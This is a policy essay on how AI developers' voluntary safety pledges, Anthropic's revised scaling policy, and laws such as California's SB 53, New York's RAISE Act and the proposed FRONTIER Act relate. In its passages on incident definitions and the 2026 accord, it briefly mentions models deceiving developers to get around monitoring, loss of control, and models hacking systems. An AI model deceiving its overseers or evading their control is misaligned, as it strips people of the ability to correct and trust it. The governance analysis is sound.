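Anthropic's remaining promises about holding back depend on its competitors. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that Anthropic will keep to its original commitments if it has a substantial lead. If rivals have strong safeguards, it plans at least to match them. Mowshowitz noticed that the company did not cover the case he considered most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong rival has weaker safeguards.

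The old policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that this added only a small risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, Mowshowitz argued that the new version goes much further, because Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous level first.

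Anthropic has also started revising the policy much more often. It made four revisions in the 29 months up to and including version 3.0, and four more by July 8, 2026, according to the changelog in version 3.4.

### Anthropic's reasons, and the charge of a broken promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer that the company had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but neither had happened. He argued that if Anthropic stopped while others went ahead, the world would be no safer, and Anthropic would lose its ability to study the most advanced models and its credibility when it warned about them. He denied that the company was making a U-turn.

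Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and pushed for the change, gave a different kind of reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the hard commitments had distorted the company's judgment. If finding a dangerous capability means halting work, the people who assess the model are under pressure to find that it is not dangerous. A Risk Report that cannot block a release gives them less reason to understate the danger. Such pressure could have affected the Opus 4.6 survey, though it may not have. The drawback of Karnofsky's solution is that a finding of danger no longer has an automatic consequence.

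Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, added that the company had found it extremely hard to specify sensible thresholds years in advance. He considered this partly a success, because companies had tried the idea voluntarily before anyone wrote a bad version of it into law. Wildeford had made almost exactly this case against early rules in his essay.

Most critics did not argue that Anthropic should have kept a bad policy. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for abandoning the commitments openly, which he thought better than quietly breaking them later, but he complained that people had relied on them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied to such criticism that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that competition might lead it to do so. He wanted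 people to judge changes on their merits, without presuming that any loosening was dishonorable. Thomas conceded more, saying that the first version and many employees' statements had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were. He said that this showed poor judgment and that he was among those who had acted poorly.

Anthropic appears to have used a power to amend the policy that it had reserved from the start, so it is hard to call the change a violation. But it withdrew the part it had once called perhaps the most notable, after benefiting from people's belief that this part was firm. Anthropic said that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, objected that "will not" would be more accurate, and concluded that voluntary commitments "simply won't work".

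Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Anthropic had cited its commitments when arguing for a voluntary approach, at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas answered that the aim had been to make such regulation more likely by showing that the practices worked. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is a more specific version of the worry that pledges delay laws, but he did not name a bill that the commitments had weakened.

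### Wildeford's "marker"

Wildeford's view of version 3.0 is known only from a paraphrase by Mowshowitz. In his second post on the policy, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz wrote that if Anthropic did not meet the rules it recommends for the whole industry, at least while it is ahead, this would be, "as Peter Wildeford put it, a marker" that its experiment in voluntary self-governance had largely failed. The wording is Mowshowitz's, and it is unclear whether Wildeford attached the same condition or made an unconditional judgment. The paraphrase is consistent with Wildeford's posts about Opus 4.6, but those came before version 3.0 and were about testing.

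The results so far are mixed under the condition as Mowshowitz states it. Anthropic aims and expects to meet the standard it recommends for the whole industry on known types of chemical and biological weapons. It offers much less assurance about AI that automates AI research. The threshold there is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a model make a strong argument that no group of users, including malicious employees with full access, could use it to cause catastrophic harm. It also wants the company to show that the model has no dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security projects, close monitoring of its internal work and systematic checks of its models, but it doesn't guarantee that these will meet the standard. It thinks such a model could arrive as early as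 2027.

Mowshowitz's deeper objection was to the phrase "strong argument". Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong, and under a similar industry-wide rule someone would have to decide for OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI too. He did not trust those companies to judge themselves, but he acknowledged that a government with a veto over releases could abuse that power.

Anthropic has continued to make voluntary commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83* that the company was one of six to sign a new White House accord on September 29, 2026.

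### How typical are Google and Anthropic?

Wildeford is not known to have assessed OpenAI, Meta or xAI in the same detail. Mowshowitz, not Wildeford, wrote that OpenAI "did the same" with GPT-5.3-Codex as Anthropic had with Opus 4.6. Judging companies one at a time also creates a bias against those that disclose the most, because they give critics more material to criticize. Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's 212-page system card for Opus 4.6 far better than anything its competitors published, and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned against punishing only the most transparent company.

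Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoid part of this problem by applying one standard to every company. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, presented at the AI ethics conference AIES, they turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024. Scores averaged 52% and ranged from 13% to OpenAI's 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%.

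The researchers scored only what companies had disclosed publicly by the end of 2024, so a low score can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without saying so publicly. The ambiguity is greatest for model weights, since a company has good reason not to publish details of its defenses. Because of the cutoff, the scores also don't reflect the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute, Anthropic's rewrite, or the decision by OpenAI, which scored 83%, not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. Even so, the study supports Wildeford's complaint about Google on a larger scale, because outsiders could not confirm that companies had kept many of these promises.

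The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, takes a broader approach in its AI Safety Index, updated in July 2026. Outside experts judge each company's safety practices as a whole and give it a letter grade, so a company that keeps its promises can still get a poor grade if those promises are weak.

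## From pledges to legal duties to disclose, 2025 to 2026

California and New York turned some of the companies' promises into law in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law on December 19. Both laws rely mainly on transparency requirements, which are legal duties to disclose safety policies, test results or incidents. A company can comply with these requirements without meeting any set standard of safety.

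### What Wildeford has endorsed

No known statement by Wildeford addresses SB 53, the RAISE Act, a federal AI bill or preemption (Congress overriding state law), though he may have made one on social media. The positions of his employer, the AI Policy Network, are not necessarily his own.

Wildeford wrote in February 2025 that voluntary commitments would probably have to become binding, but did not name a disclosure law. A year later, in his posts on Claude Opus 4.6, he asked for independent evaluators with real authority and wrote that transparency could not replace oversight. He is not known to have said which law should provide that oversight.

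His support for disclosure laws is a fairly safe inference from those statements. He wanted lawmakers to require practices that companies had already tried, and by 2025 several companies had been publishing safety frameworks and model cards for a year or more. He also complained that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 was thin, late and impossible to check. A law can set a deadline and minimum contents, which would deal with the lateness and some of the thinness. But in those remarks he did not address the questions that divide people over these laws, such as how large the fines should be or whether Congress should override the states.

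### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that most of the law's duties apply only to "large frontier developers". These are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

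The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties:

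- **Framework.** A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to cover the company's thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights.
- **Report at release.** Every frontier developer must publish a report by the time it makes a new model available. A large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part.
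- **Internal use.** A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months.
- **Incidents.** Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

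The incident reports are confidential, and the public gets only an anonymized annual summary. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

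Employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks may report a substantial danger to the authorities, and their employer must not retaliate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. This protection matters under a disclosure law because an employee may be the only person able to tell the state that a published report is false.

California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include publishing nothing, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and breaking the company's own framework. A company has a defense to a false-statement claim if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

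### The same broken promise under a pledge and under the law

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in March 2025, before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The table compares what a company in Google's position was expected to do under the voluntary commitments with what the law would now require.

| | White House and Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the report | None | By the time of release |
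| Test results | Safety evaluations, in no set detail | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results |
| Outside testers | Explain how they take part, "if at all" | State the extent of their involvement |
| If the company fails | Public criticism | Lawsuit by the attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |

Google did not miss a deadline under the commitments by publishing late, but a company that did the same under SB 53 with a model above the computing threshold would be in violation on the day of release. Calling the release a "preview" would probably not exempt it. The law exempts a model that a company shares mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it, but Google was offering Gemini 2.5 Pro to the general public.

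The fine is small for a company of this size. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so it took in $1 million every minute and a half. In the prisoner's dilemma in Wildeford's essay, such a penalty hardly changes what a company gains by cutting corners. The lawsuit itself probably deters more than the fine, since a finding that a company broke a safety law is harder to dismiss than a complaint that it broke the spirit of a pledge.

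SB 53 would not have fixed everything Wildeford disliked about Google's report. It sets no minimum length and does not require raw results, so a six-page model card could comply if it contained the required summaries.

### What the law leaves to the company

SB 53 does not prescribe particular standards, and an analysis for the California State Assembly noted the same of an earlier version of the bill. Each company chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards. It needs no permission to release a model and has no duty to pause. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why.

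Under SB 53, a large developer may also weaken its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A rewrite like version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would therefore be lawful, as long as the company explained it. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy, so promises that appear only in the RSP are still not legal duties.

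SB 53 requires a company to comply with whatever it writes in its framework, which gives it another reason, on top of liability, to keep its promises vague.

New York's law is similar. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), it requires the largest developers to have safety and security protocols for severe risks, such as help with making bioweapons. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

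### Whether disclosure is enough

Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the experts who led the study behind SB 53, said in a statement published by the Governor of California (2025) that the law moved the state toward "trust but verify". The law is weaker on verification than on trust, as legislators considered requiring annual independent audits from 2030 but dropped the idea before the final vote.

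The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sees SB 53's reliance on transparency as its main defect, arguing in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". Readers of a published summary learn what a company claims to have found, but not whether the tests were any good or whether the safeguards work as described. SB 53 does not stop a company from basing a crucial judgment on a survey of its own staff, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6.

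More disclosure would not fully solve this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that companies have good reason to keep many security details confidential and that outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest. It proposes auditing, in which independent experts get secure access to non-public information and check a company's claims against it. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. It finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in older industries.

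Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, took a similar view by June 2026, when it said that transparency was no longer enough. This is notable because Anthropic would have to obey any stricter rule, although large companies can afford audits more easily than smaller rivals.

The argument for requiring only disclosure for now is that nobody knows enough to do more. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to start with structured transparency and build evidence for later rules, which is close to Wildeford's warning about regulating too early. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reviews a policy blueprint that would go further by calling for outside audits and comparable reports, and finds that these depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. It also warns that Congress might override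 state laws quickly and leave the slower work of building an audit system unfinished.

Others think even disclosure laws go too far. In testimony to Congress, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that a "confusing patchwork" of state rules burdens developers. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects that the New York law gives state officials power that belongs with the legislature. The complaint about burden is weaker against SB 53 than against broader AI laws, because few companies train models large enough to be covered, and most of those had already promised to publish frameworks. There is a patchwork, since California and New York set different deadlines for reporting incidents. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier AI bills in five states share the same core requirement, a published safety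 framework, so a company that complies with one has already done much of what the others require.

### The federal bills

A single federal law would remove the patchwork of state rules, but its value depends on what replaces them. When Congress has preempted state law on a new technology, it has usually put a federal rule in place, according to a Carnegie Endowment history (2025). The first attempts to preempt state AI laws offered little in exchange, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

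The proposals of summer 2026 offered more. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June draft with duties much like California's: a published framework, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The draft would add independent auditors, licensed and overseen by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

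In July, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, says it would build "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers". Competition could lower the cost of audits, but verifiers competing for developers' business would have a reason to be lenient, so the rigor of the audits would depend heavily on who oversees the verifiers.

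*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) improves on SB 53 in at least one respect. The U.S. House of Representatives' text, dated July 22, defines any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control of the model, as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured. If a foreign government stole a model's weights but had not yet used them, the developer would have to report the theft under the federal bill but not under California's law.

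In return, the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, with exceptions for matters such as the protection of minors and the states' own purchases of AI. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for not making this override depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the duty to disclose, perhaps as compelled speech, the ban on state rules could survive, leaving developers with fewer obligations than they have now. According to the commentary, one added sentence would fix this.

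Audits also would not give the government control over releases. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* calls a federal draft with twice-yearly audits a "visibility" bill, because a developer that did badly in an audit could still deploy its model. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposed combining disclosure and outside assurance with safety standards. Developers would also report quarterly on how far they had automated their own AI research, and report any material change within four business days.

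The FRONTIER Act had not become law by September 30, 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that day described Congress as at an impasse and President Trump as still opposed to federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". Bills that have not passed by the end of this Congress on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to increase its oversight of AI companies, which may lead to hearings before it leads to new laws.

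### The White House accord of September 2026

With Congress deadlocked, the Trump administration returned to pledges. On September 29, 2026, a year to the day after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, did not sign.

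The companies promised to use internal controls to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models, and to give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into systems. They agreed to independent audits and to progress reviews by an independent board committee. Mascellino (2026) also reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord was voluntary, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

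Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, judged it "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

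The September text set no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

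These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, since anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company can meet that deadline by signing a contract, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. SB 53 could give the promise some legal force in California. If a company wrote the audit into the framework it publishes there, it would have to carry out the audit or risk a fine.

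Wildeford is not known to have responded to the accord. It includes the outside scrutiny he asked for in February, but the announced terms give the auditors no power to delay a release.
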